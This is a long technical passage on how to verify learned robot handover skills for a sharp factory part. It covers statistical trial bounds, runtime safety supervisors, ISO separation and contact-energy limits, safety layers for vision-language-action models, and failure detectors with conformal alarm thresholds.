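Simulated runs can also support a statistical guarantee. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) describes software that alternates between training a policy and testing it on fresh random scenarios. If the policy breaks a safety constraint in a scenario, the software adds that scenario to the training set, adjusts the policy and restarts the test. Once the policy passes, the software enlarges the range of starting conditions and repeats the process. The method gives 99% confidence that the final policy violates its constraints, or misses a stated level of performance, in at most 1% of scenarios from that range.

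The team tried this on a cart that balances a pole and on a four-rotor drone. The ranges that passed were 6.14 and 224 times larger than those for which a conventional controller had a mathematical proof. None of the policies trained with four versions of reinforcement learning passed. They violated the constraints in 2.55% to 54% of scenarios, depending on the version and the range.

The conventional controller had the strongest theoretical guarantee, but it failed on the real drone with a powerful fan blowing at it. Its proof relied on an approximate model of the drone's motion, and the real drone differed from that model even before the fan was on. Similarly, policies that had passed the statistical test for only the smallest range couldn't complete the drone's course in a more detailed simulator. The team concluded that a policy needs a large verified range before it moves to real hardware.

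This process takes too much time and computing power to repeat for every lesson at the bench. Training on 1,000 processor cores took 1.5 to 2.5 hours for the cart and 14 to 32 hours for the drone. Neither task involved a person or used camera images as input to the policy.

Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, start from demonstrations, which makes their work closer to the bracket. They first learn a range of possible policies $P_0$ from examples. They then adjust it to a better range $P$ by practising in $N$ simulated environments, each with a different object. If new environments come from the same source, then with probability $1-\delta$ the average cost $C$, such as the rate of failure, satisfies

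$$C_{\text{new}}(P) \le C_{\text{practice}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ measures how far practice has moved the policies from what the demonstrations taught. A large change raises the bound, because the policies may have become too specialised to the practice objects. With 500 environments and $\delta = 0.01$, the square-root term is 0.092 even if practice doesn't change the policies.

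The team used 300 simulated demonstrations, which took about an hour to record, to teach an arm to pick up mugs. Policies learned from the demonstrations alone succeeded 83.3% of the time. After practice in 500 environments, the success rate was guaranteed to be at least 93.0% by a slightly tighter version of the formula, and measured at 98.4% in new simulated environments. A real arm then picked up the mug in 74 of 75 attempts.

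The results for pushing boxes were less clear. The guarantee for the easier version of the task was 88.8%, and the real arm succeeded with 12, 13 and 14 of the 15 boxes in three sets of trials. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences in physics reduced its performance. Chance could also explain the result, because an arm that succeeded exactly 88.8% of the time would manage 12 or fewer in nearly a quarter of sets of 15.

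Using this method for the bracket would require a simulator that can produce hundreds of varied parts and people. A 93% guarantee is also far too low if the remaining 7% includes cuts.

### Three hundred clean handovers

Physical trials need no model of the arm, camera or policy, and they work for a policy of any size. The factory uses a blunt dummy that looks and weighs the same as the bracket, has the arm hand it over many times, and counts how often the edge that would be sharp on the real bracket comes too close to a hand. Only dangerous failures should count, because if dropped parts counted too, a skill with MT3's 78% success rate would have less than a 1% chance of completing twenty trials without a failure.

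Suppose the arm completes $n$ independent trials without a dangerous failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If each trial takes a minute and the worker teaches five new skills a week, the cost rises quickly:

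| Trials per skill, with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Testing per week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1.7 hours |
| 59 | 5% | 4.9 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |

Proving a bound of 1% would therefore occupy the arm, and someone to receive the parts, for more than half of a normal working week. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. The 5% allowance for error also means that if all 250 skills taught in a year failed slightly more than 1% of the time, about twelve would still pass.

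One per cent is a high rate of dangerous handovers for a robot that passes blades to people. At sixty handovers an hour, that is one roughly every hour and forty minutes. Robot safety functions often have to reach performance level d, which requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing that rate by trials alone would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years.

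The two figures measure different things. A dangerous failure leaves a safety function unable to act when needed, and engineers estimate how often this happens largely from component data. A dangerous handover brings the edge too close to someone but may not cut them. Even so, the figures are so far apart that an afternoon of trials can't support a learned skill with the kind of evidence that supports a protective stop.

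### Getting more out of each trial

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for calculating the tightest lower bound on a success rate that a given number of trials can support. In one experiment, a robot poured ice from a red cup in 38 of 50 trials, or 76%, which supports a claim at 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 64.1%. The method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before calculating the bound, so two laboratories with identical results would report slightly different bounds, which an assessor may find hard to accept.

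They also bound measurements such as distance. After 50 handovers, a standard formula for this gives a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 50}} \approx 0.17.$$

If the edge never came closer than 13 centimetres in testing, the factory can claim with 95% confidence that at most 17% of handovers come closer than that. Counting violations of a ten-centimetre limit lowers the figure to about 6%, but only if the limit was chosen in advance. The 17% margin applies to every distance, so the assessor can choose the limit after seeing the data. Vincent and colleagues use a slightly tighter version of this margin.

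Trials also become misleading if the tester decides when to stop by looking at the results. A skill that fails dangerously 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through twenty trials without a dangerous failure. If the tester runs up to ten sets of twenty trials and stops at the first set without one, the chance that the skill passes rises to about 40%.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares the success rates of two policies and lets people check the results after every trial. The test has a maximum number of trials, set beforehand, and divides the permitted chance of a false conclusion evenly across the trials. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind.

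In one experiment, a two-armed robot tried to fold a red towel using one of two policies from the same training run. The policy that had trained for longer succeeded in 92% of trials, compared with 56% for the other. The test detected the difference after 19 to 23 trials of each policy, instead of the planned 50. The better policy's error in predicting the demonstrator's actions was only about 16% lower, so prediction error was a poor guide to how much worse the other policy would perform.

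Small differences still require many trials. The test had not reached a decision after 100 trials each of two policies that put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of trials. In a simulated task, it took 225 trials of each policy to distinguish success rates of 0% and 3%, with a 1% chance of a false conclusion. Distinguishing a skill that never endangers the worker from one that does so in 3% of handovers would be equally hard. The factory could use the test to find out fairly quickly whether re-teaching the bracket handover made the arm drop fewer brackets, but the difference in dangerous handovers might be too small to detect.

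### When the trials don't resemble the work

All these statistics hold only if later use resembles the trials. Vincent and colleagues' robot succeeded in 38 of 50 trials when no other red object was in view. With a second red object on the table, it succeeded in only 4 of 50, often failing to grasp the cup. They had expected this change to cause trouble, but some effects were harder to predict. In simulation, changing colours greatly reduced success in two of five tasks and did little harm in the other three. A factory therefore can't rely on common sense to predict which changes to the bench will matter.

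Repeated trials also tend to be too similar. Suppose one worker in ten reaches for parts in a way that the bracket skill can't handle. If three workers each take part in 100 trials, the factory has tested only three cases of variation between people, and there is a 73% chance that none of the three reaches this way. The factory would then have 300 clean trials and report a bound of 1%, although the skill would be dangerous for a tenth of the staff.

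Some unfamiliar conditions are inevitable, and their effect on the bound is easy to calculate. If 5% of real handovers happen under conditions that the trials never included, the trials give no information about those. In the worst case, all of them are dangerous, and the bound rises from 1% to

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 100\% \approx 6\%.$$

Vincent and colleagues advise writing a test plan before the first trial, including how to choose the starting conditions. They also warn against letting conditions change during the trials, such as when daylight fades. A factory could go further and draw the tray position, the receiving worker and the lighting at random from a list of the conditions found across all shifts, though the list would still leave out parts not yet in use, such as next year's bracket.

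The policy also has to stay the same throughout the trials. If the worker corrects the arm after its 200th trial, she creates a new policy, and the earlier trials don't count towards its bound. If a robot learns from a video without changing its weights, the video has to stay the same as well, because a different recording can make the same network behave differently.

People's behaviour also changes after the trials are over. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that operators become less cautious as they get used to a machine, cutting corners and leaving less room around obstacles. In her first week, a worker may wait until the arm has stopped before reaching for the bracket. Six months later, she may reach while it is still moving, partly because it has never hurt her.

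### Teaching and testing in virtual or mixed reality

The worker could also teach the first lessons without the blade. In virtual reality, she would wear a headset and teach a simulated arm. In mixed reality, she would see the real bench with simulated objects added, so a real arm could hold a blunt dummy that looks to her like the bracket.

This would make some useful lessons safe. She could let a half-trained arm make mistakes and correct them, as DAgger requires. She could also guide the edge towards her own hand, which she must never do with a real blade, and mark the result as forbidden. A few such examples from different sides of the bench would make clear whether the rule is to point the edge away from people or towards the window. She could also review the worst handovers that falsification software has found and judge whether they are realistic.

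The simulated bench would have to reproduce the causes of failure, including the bracket's weight, how it slips in the gripper and the camera's view when a glove covers half of it. In Ren and colleagues' tests with boxes, imperfect images from a real depth camera may have hurt a policy that had performed well in simulation. A mixed-reality bench avoids part of this problem because the arm, the gripper and the dummy's weight are real.

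The worker's behaviour is harder to reproduce. A person who knows that a blade is simulated may reach for it more casually than for a real one, or more slowly because the headset is awkward. To run thousands of automatic tests, the factory would need a computer model of the worker, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that no model of a typical person exists. People differ in age, ability and background, and they adapt to the robot over hours to months.

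Eder and colleagues suggested a calibration phase to fit a robot to its operator before work begins, because the effects of contact vary greatly from person to person. A mixed-reality session could do this by recording how early and how fast each worker reaches. But each new worker would then need a session before taking her first bracket.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also describe a way to use an imperfect model of a person. Engineers state what they assume about her behaviour and guarantee the robot's behaviour only while that assumption holds. For the bracket, they might assume that she doesn't reach until the arm has stopped. If she reaches early, the guarantee no longer holds, so the factory also needs equipment at the bench that can detect this and respond before her hand gets to the edge.

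## Limits enforced while the robot runs

An engineer who can't prove anything about the bracket skill could put a trusted component, called a supervisor or shield, between the skill and the motors. The supervisor checks each action the learned policy proposes and replaces unsafe ones. The engineer then has to prove only that the supervisor works. The worker can re-teach the handover as often as she likes, because the supervisor stays the same.

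### A trusted component around an untrusted skill

A supervised robot has four parts. The untrusted policy proposes actions, and a monitor measures whatever matters for safety, such as the distance between the arm and the worker's hand. The fallback is a behaviour simple enough to prove safe, usually braking to a stop. A switching rule determines when the fallback takes over, which must happen while the fallback can still succeed. If the arm needs 15 centimetres to brake, a rule that waits until the arm is 10 centimetres from a hand switches too late.

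Control engineers call this the Simplex architecture. They developed it in the 1990s to run new, more capable control software with a simpler, well-tested controller in reserve. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) applies it to aircraft. In the demonstration, a neural network steered a taxiing aircraft, using camera images to estimate its distance from the centre line. The engineers deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. Separate monitors estimated the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, inertial sensors and conventional image processing, and the supervisor slowed or stopped the aircraft when it was heading too far off the line. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the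 runway.

Cofer also describes the same idea in ASTM F3269-17, a standard for drones. Its developers want the American aviation authority to accept such monitors as sufficient, so that a manufacturer could change the complex software without recertifying the whole vehicle. The factory would like the same arrangement for its arm. But Cofer asks whether engineers can build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can for the taxiing aircraft, because several well-understood instruments measure its position, but no comparable instrument detects whether the object in a gripper is sharp.

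In 2018, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning to block dangerous actions that a learner would otherwise try. Their software builds the shield from a formula in temporal logic. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, software can translate such a formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. For the rule "the gripper stays closed until the worker holds the bracket", the states could be "not yet held", "held" and "violated". While the automaton is in "not yet held", the shield blocks any command to open the gripper.

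Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich develops shields for arms that move close to people. The shield in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) stops the arm before anyone can touch it. Before each short step, the software adds a braking manoeuvre to the planned motion and calculates all the space the arm could occupy before it stops. It also calculates where each part of the person's body could be by then, assuming a top speed of 1.6 metres per second in any direction. If the two regions don't overlap, the arm takes the step. If they do, it brakes using the last manoeuvre that passed the check. An arm that starts at rest therefore always has a verified way to stop.

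### What a supervisor can enforce

*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) states that monitoring can ensure only safety properties. A supervisor can block an action only if it can establish from the behaviour so far that the action would break a rule. It can never establish this for a liveness property such as "the worker eventually gets her bracket".

Rushby's example is an Airbus A340 that was flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 when two of its engines stopped. The tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer issued correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. The aircraft violated the liveness property that fuel eventually moves between the tanks. A monitor could have checked a version with a deadline, such as "the pumps run at least once an hour".

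Enforcing a deadline is harder than checking it, because a monitor that detects the arm still holding the bracket after twenty seconds can only report the failure. To enforce the deadline, the supervisor has to switch to a fallback while there is still time for it to finish the job. Braking alone would not do this. A suitably constrained SEDS motion, for example, can provably reach the handover point within 7.4 seconds, so the supervisor would have to switch to it after 12.6 seconds at the latest.

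A supervisor also can't fully enforce some safety properties, such as "the edge never touches a hand", because it controls the robot's arm but not the worker's hand.

A fair test of a supervisor has to measure how much work the arm still does, because an arm that never moves obeys every limit on its own motion.

### Keeping a metre apart

A common rule for robots near people is to stop the arm before anyone can reach it. ISO/TS 15066 gives the distance that this requires. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces its formula:

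$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

Suppose the arm is moving towards the worker at 1.0 metre per second, and she is moving towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and then 0.3 seconds to brake steadily to a stop.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | How far the worker moves before the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
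| $S_r$ | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | How far the arm moves while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| $C + Z_d + Z_r$ | Allowances for her reach and for errors in locating her and the robot | assumed | 0.11 m |
| $S_p$ | Required separation | | 1.00 m |

Nearly two thirds of the distance comes from the worker's movement. If the arm moves at half the speed and brakes equally hard, the required distance falls to 0.60 metres. Even when the arm is barely moving, the required distance is 0.27 metres, because she can cover 0.16 metres during its reaction time and the allowances add another 0.11. A handover ends with her hand on the bracket, so the arm can't complete one while keeping the required distance.

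The robot could stop and hold out the bracket while the person is still a metre away, then let her walk up and take it. That would satisfy the formula, but she would have to step back before each handover and grasp a stationary blade.

The required distance is also only as reliable as the times used to calculate it. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that functional-safety standards require validated worst-case values. If the software that detects people usually responds in 0.1 seconds but occasionally takes 0.5, the calculation has to use 0.5, which roughly doubles the required distance to 2.04 metres.

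Even this rule depends on what the arm is carrying. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* includes the tool and any attached parts in the space that the moving robot may occupy. If the monitor is still set for a housing when the arm carries a bracket that sticks out ten centimetres further, the bracket's edge can come ten centimetres closer to the worker than the monitor allows for.

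The standards behind this calculation have changed. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 now contains the rules on both separation monitoring and limits on contact. The figure of 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, which ISO (2024) revised, adding a calculation of dynamic separation distances for mobile applications. Integrators should take the formula and values from the current editions. But no plausible change to the values would allow a robot to bring a part to someone's hand under this rule, because every arm takes time to react and the person can keep moving during that time.

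### How hard the arm may touch someone

If the arm has to come within touching distance, the remaining option is to limit how much a touch can hurt. The final draft of the 2025 standard allows contact below limits on force, pressure or energy that vary by body part. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents a newer version of the Munich shield that uses the energy limits.

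When the calculated regions overlap, this shield, called SARA, checks what kind of contact is possible. A contact is constrained if the arm clamps a body part against something, such as the bench or another part of the arm, and unconstrained if the body part can move away. SARA rules out clamping if the gap is wider than the body part or if the arm is moving away from the surface. It then compares the arm's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part, kind of contact and tool shape, and brakes the arm if the energy exceeds the limit at any point in the planned motion.

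The limits for a hand vary greatly with shape. The last column gives roughly how fast an arm could move with a clamped hand in its way, based on $E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ and an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms. Thumm and colleagues calculated that mass for their own arm in one experiment.

| Shape of contact | Limit, hand free to move | Limit, hand clamped | Speed at the clamped limit |
|---|---|---|---|
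| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Sheet | 0.9 J | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Wedge | 2.0 J | 0.05 J | 0.15 m/s |
| Edge | 0.375 J | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

The limit for a wedge against a free hand is higher than the limit for a blunt surface because it comes from experiments on skin damage, which used animal dew claws in place of human skin. The blunt-surface limits come from the ISO draft, whose limits roughly match studies of when contact begins to hurt.

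This table is the main test of the claim that a factory can approve one set of limits and let the worker teach anything inside them. Suppose the limit is 0.49 joules, the one for blunt contact, because the assessor approved the arm for plastic housings. Even with every component working and the arm within its approved limits, the monitor would let the arm press a bracket's edge into a clamped hand with more than 24 times the energy allowed for an edge.

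At 0.25 metres per second, a conventional "safe" speed, the arm in the example still carries 0.13 joules, more than six times the limit for contact between an edge and a clamped hand. The ISO draft's reduced-speed mode treats any contact below that speed as safe, but it permits only blunt shapes. Thumm and colleagues note that no ISO standard had set force limits for sharp contacts when they wrote. The 2025 edition includes clauses on assessing contacts with operators and on the shape and surfaces of grippers and other tools, according to ISO's contents list.

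The factory could instead apply the edge limits from the beginning, whatever the arm is holding. In simulation, this reduced the motion the arm completed by surprisingly little. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as building a tower of blocks and assembling a module, and simulated an arm moving parts around in the same space. For each rule, they measured how much of its motion the arm completed relative to an arm with no supervision. The figures below are for sharp tools.

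| Rule | Motion completed | Proof covers sharp tools |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last moment that still avoids contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.5% | Yes |

With a blunt tool, the robot completed 92.6% of the motion under the SARA shield, almost the same as with a sharp one. In a test with the edge setting, a real arm completed 93.7%. The team also had the arm strike a force sensor with four tool shapes, using the settings for five parts of the body, and none of the measured forces exceeded its limit.

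However, the arm in these tests worked beside people without handing them anything. Most possible contacts left them free to move away, which is why the tool's shape made so little difference. During a handover, the hand is always close to the part and may be resting on the bench. Applying the edge limit for a clamped hand throughout a 40-centimetre approach would make it take about four seconds instead of less than one, which many factories could accept.

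Permanent edge limits would therefore solve much of the problem, but they control only the energy that the robot's arm contributes. Thumm and colleagues assume that the person doesn't move into a harmful contact. The ISO draft gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, so a hand reaching at 1.6 metres per second carries about 0.77 joules. Even if the robot's arm is still, that is twice the limit for an edge against a free hand. The worker could also cut herself by closing her fingers on the edge and pulling, which involves hardly any impact.

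### A supervisor that finds its own way to the goal

If a supervisor can only stop the robot, it can't finish the handover. In October 2026, Kumar and colleagues described a supervisor with a fallback that also leads the robot to the goal. This supervisor works with any method of learning the motion.

The supervisor models the gripper as a point with a position and velocity, controlled by choosing its acceleration. Software divides the possible positions and velocities into a grid of cells and reduces the possible accelerations to a finite list. For each cell and acceleration, it computes every cell the gripper could be in one time step later, allowing for disturbances and measurement errors.

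Then it finds the cells from which success is certain, called the winning set. It starts with the goal cells and repeatedly adds every safe cell from which at least one acceleration is sure to lead into the cells it already has, until there are no more to add. A cell can be safe and still be outside the winning set. In the simulations, the gripper could travel at up to 0.4 metres per second and brake at up to 2 metres per second squared, so it needed four centimetres to stop from full speed. A gripper heading straight for a wall at full speed from three centimetres away is therefore in a cell outside the set.

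While the robot runs, an ordinary controller tries to follow the learned motion and proposes an acceleration $u$. The supervisor predicts the path over the time $\Delta t$ until the next decision,

$$x(t) = x + tv + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2u, \qquad 0 \le t \le \Delta t,$$

and widens it to allow for disturbances. If every cell the widened path could touch is in the winning set, the proposed acceleration goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise the supervisor looks up the accelerations that keep the gripper inside the winning set. From these it selects one that departs little from the learned motion and from the previous command. In simulation it did this ten times a second.

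This check establishes that the arm can still reach the goal, but doesn't guarantee that it will. If the learned motion had a false goal inside the winning set, the arm could stop there and still pass every later check. An engineer could fix this by setting a deadline, after which the supervisor moves the arm along the shortest certified route to the goal.

Kumar and colleagues tested the supervisor in 300 simulated trials of handwriting shapes, using three methods of learning the motion. They compared the supervisor with the filter of Nawaz and colleagues, which combines a Lyapunov condition with a barrier condition.

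| Result | Symbolic supervisor | Lyapunov-barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without a violation | 95.67% | 65.67% |
| Collided | 0% | 18% |
| Exceeded the acceleration limit | 0% | 43.33% |
| Returned to the learned path | 93.33% | 53.33% |

The supervisor also kept the robot closer to the learned paths, but the motion was less smooth because the supervisor could choose only from a list of accelerations.

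The way Kumar and colleagues ran the comparison may explain some of the filter's poor results. They loosened its barrier condition so that its solver would always find an answer, but a barrier that the solver may violate doesn't rule out collisions. They also kept the settings from the filter's original paper. Because the filter controls velocity without explicitly commanding acceleration, they had to infer its accelerations from changes in speed. They also attribute some of its failures to speed-limit violations, but their results table lists none.

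The supervisor's own record of no collisions is encouraging, but only 217 of the trials included obstacles. By the statistics for clean trials, that supports a collision rate of at most about 1.4% with 95% confidence. Any stronger claim rests on the proof, which requires these conditions:

- The grid's list of possible next cells includes everything the real gripper could do.
- The safe region and the goal region on the grid are sound approximations of the real ones.
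- The acceleration that the arm produces differs from the commanded one by no more than the assumed disturbance.
- The model of the workspace and its obstacles matches the real ones, once a safety margin is added.
- That margin is large enough to cover the gripper and tool, because the grid tracks only one point.

A longer part can break the last condition. If the integrator chose a margin that just covers a gripper holding a housing, a bracket may stick out beyond it. The supervisor will then certify a motion that brings the blade too close to the worker's wrist, because the tracked point stays at a safe distance. The grid also has no cells for orientation, so the direction the edge points never makes an acceleration count as unsafe. The gripper kept the same orientation throughout the tests on a real arm.

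Thirteen of the 300 trials failed, twelve of them with motions learned by a neural network. The main causes were timeouts and violations of the arm's joint limits. The joint-limit failures occur because the supervisor treats the gripper as a point, so it may choose a path that the joints can't follow. Including the positions and speeds of all the joints would make the grid far too large to compute, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

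All the obstacles in the 300 trials were stationary, so the software could calculate the winning set in advance. For moving obstacles, a separate computer has to recalculate it while the arm runs. The proof then also requires that the surroundings change no faster than the updates arrive and that the computer always finds a winning set. When the team tested this on the real arm with a virtual obstacle, the software requested an update every 400 milliseconds. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second would travel 64 centimetres in that time.

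If the computer finds no winning set, the arm may carry out the uncertified action that the ordinary controller proposed. At the bench, this could happen when the worker's arms block every route to the handover point, which is when returning control to the learned skill is most dangerous. *CSymPlan* (Narendra, Saini and colleagues, 2026), the method on which the supervisor is built, is more cautious. When no certified action exists, the robot holds its position, plans again or stops. It also rejects out-of-date commands. Integrators should insist on this behaviour. Like the supervisor, CSymPlan certifies only the gripper's position, so the arm's elbow could still hit someone.

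### Safety layers for vision-language-action models

These supervisors need the locations of obstacles, but the images and instructions that a vision-language-action model receives don't include a list of things to avoid. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses another large model to supply that list. Its safety layer, AEGIS, works without retraining the robot's own model.

AEGIS uses a vision-language model to identify the single most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton", from the task instruction and a camera image. Detection software finds that object in the image, and depth cameras locate it in three dimensions. AEGIS then encloses the obstacle in one ellipsoid and the gripper in another. A barrier function keeps the ellipsoids apart while changing the action output by the robot's model as little as possible. The correction takes about a third of a millisecond.

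Hu and colleagues proved that the gripper can't hit the obstacle, then tested AEGIS on 1,600 simulated tasks with everyday objects in the way. Without AEGIS, the model avoided every collision in 17.1% of tasks. With AEGIS, this rose to 68.9%, or to 77.9% when the gripper could move but not turn. The robot also completed more tasks because it knocked over fewer things.

The robot collided with something in nearly a third of the tasks. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof assumes that the vision-language model identifies the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the collisions to failures of these assumptions, and others to parts of the arm that the layer doesn't control. Sometimes the robot avoided the obstacle but couldn't finish the task, because the detour had led it into situations that were rare in its training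 data.

A handover would fit these assumptions even less well. AEGIS protects only one obstacle, but the worker has two hands. To remove stray measurements, its software discards the 20% of points furthest from the object's centre, and on an outstretched hand those could be the fingertips. The ellipsoid around the gripper doesn't grow when the gripper picks up a bracket. The arm also has to reach the worker's hand, so treating the hand purely as an obstacle would prevent the handover.

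Newer work addresses some of these weaknesses. Two papers from September 2026, *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* and *VLPSA*, extend protection beyond the gripper, and the first also deals with moving hazards. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) guides the filter with the robot model's attention, its internal weighting of what it sees. The paper also distinguishes layers like AEGIS, which prevent collisions, from an approach by Brunke and colleagues that enforces semantic constraints, which depend on what an object is as well as where it is. "Keep the cut edge away from people" is a semantic constraint, so the bracket needs this kind of layer.

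*Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes removing the supervisor, a barrier filter, after training. The robot's model first acts without protection while the filter records the corrections it would have made, and then trains on those corrections. This could make the model's behaviour safer, and the factory could use a blunt dummy while collecting the corrections. But the filter is the only component with a proof, and without it the retrained model is again an untrusted policy.

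### Who enters the sharp edge

Every supervisor in this section depends on information about the part. Someone chose the "edge" setting for Thumm and colleagues' shield and has to choose the safety margin for the symbolic supervisor too. The 2025 standard has clauses on setting the payload and the tool's reference point, which the integrator would normally do when installing the arm. The worker who teaches the bracket handover months later has no reason to open the safety settings and may not have permission to.

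She could mark any sharp edges on a picture of the part, but she might miss one. A vision-language model could examine each new part automatically, and would probably recognise a bare metal edge most of the time. AEGIS shows how much protection can be lost when such a model makes a mistake. The model would also be about as hard to verify as the policy it supervises, which is the difficulty Cofer raised.

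The factory can make classification mistakes less dangerous by having the supervisor apply the edge limits and a generous margin to every new part until a qualified person has classified it as blunt. A vision-language model could tighten these limits further, but never loosen them. The arm would then only slow down if the model mistook a housing for a blade, and the default limits would still apply if it failed to recognise a blade.

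This default covers only the hazards that someone thought of when choosing it. If next year's part comes hot from an oven, the edge limits would let the arm press it slowly and gently against the worker's hand.

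## Detecting that a learned skill is failing

Unlike a supervisor, a failure detector does not need a list of hazards. It learns from recordings what successful runs of a skill look like, and raises an alarm when the current run looks different or stops making progress. The robot then stops or asks a person for help. The drawback is that nobody can prove the detector will catch a given failure.

### What a detector measures

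Most detectors compute a score that should rise when the skill goes wrong. One option is to score how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, train a network to turn each observation from successful demonstrations into numbers that resemble random noise from a bell curve. When an observation is unlike the training data, the numbers tend to be too large, and the score is the sum of their squares. Their method, FAIL-Detect, needs no examples of failure, so a factory does not have to collect data from accidents to use it.

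A policy that keeps changing its mind is another sign of trouble. Many current policies plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again. If a policy plans sixteen steps and executes eight, the second half of the old plan covers the same eight steps as the first half of the new one. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, compare these overlapping parts. Two sound plans can differ by chance, for instance by passing an obstacle on different sides, so the software draws many plans each time and measures the distance $\hat{D}_i$ between the old set and the new one. It adds up the distances during the run:

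$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} \hat{D}_i.$$

The running total catches a slight but persistent jitter that no single comparison would reveal.

A policy can also fail while acting consistently, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model that uses the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit to decide whether the robot is still making progress. They call the combined detector Sentinel. The model they used, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to respond, which they considered acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs urgent attention. In one simulated task, when it was given a single image instead of the video, it classified every run as a failure.

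The detector in *SAFE* (2025) uses the internal features of a vision-language-action model, the numbers the model computes just before it produces an action. In one simulated benchmark, these features moved into the same region whenever the robot was failing, whatever the task. A small network learns to recognise such patterns from successful and failed runs, and adds less than a millisecond of computing time per step.

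### Setting the alarm threshold

A score is useful only with a threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing one from past runs, without assumptions about how the scores are distributed. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The skill completes $n$ successful runs, and the software records the highest score in each.
2. The software sorts these $n$ scores from lowest to highest.
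3. For a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, it takes the score at rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up".
4. In each new run, it raises an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

If a new successful run resembles the $n$ past successful runs, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks among their highest scores. With 99 past runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of those scores. Only five of the 100 ranks lie above it, so at most 5% of successful runs trigger an alarm. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a constant threshold of this kind, set at the 90th percentile. Xu and colleagues vary the threshold during the run because normal scores change as a task proceeds.

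With few runs, the method has little room to work. The strictest threshold it can justify is the highest score so far, and a new successful run exceeds that with probability

$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

| Successful runs | Lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee | False alarms per hour at sixty handovers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 10 |
| 10 | 9% | 5 or 6 |
| 19 | 5% | 3 |
| 99 | 1% | fewer than 1 |

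If the worker's five demonstrations counted as calibration runs, the lowest rate the factory could guarantee would be about 17%. Even that is optimistic, because she was guiding the arm and the skill has yet to run by itself. A network trained on those demonstrations will also probably score them as more familiar than later runs. The factory therefore needs 19 new successful runs to guarantee a 5% rate, which would take about 24 attempts at MT3's success rate of 78%. If the worker then re-teaches the skill, its scores may change and the factory has to collect the runs again.

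The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs the factory might have recorded. About one set in seven would give a real rate above 10%.

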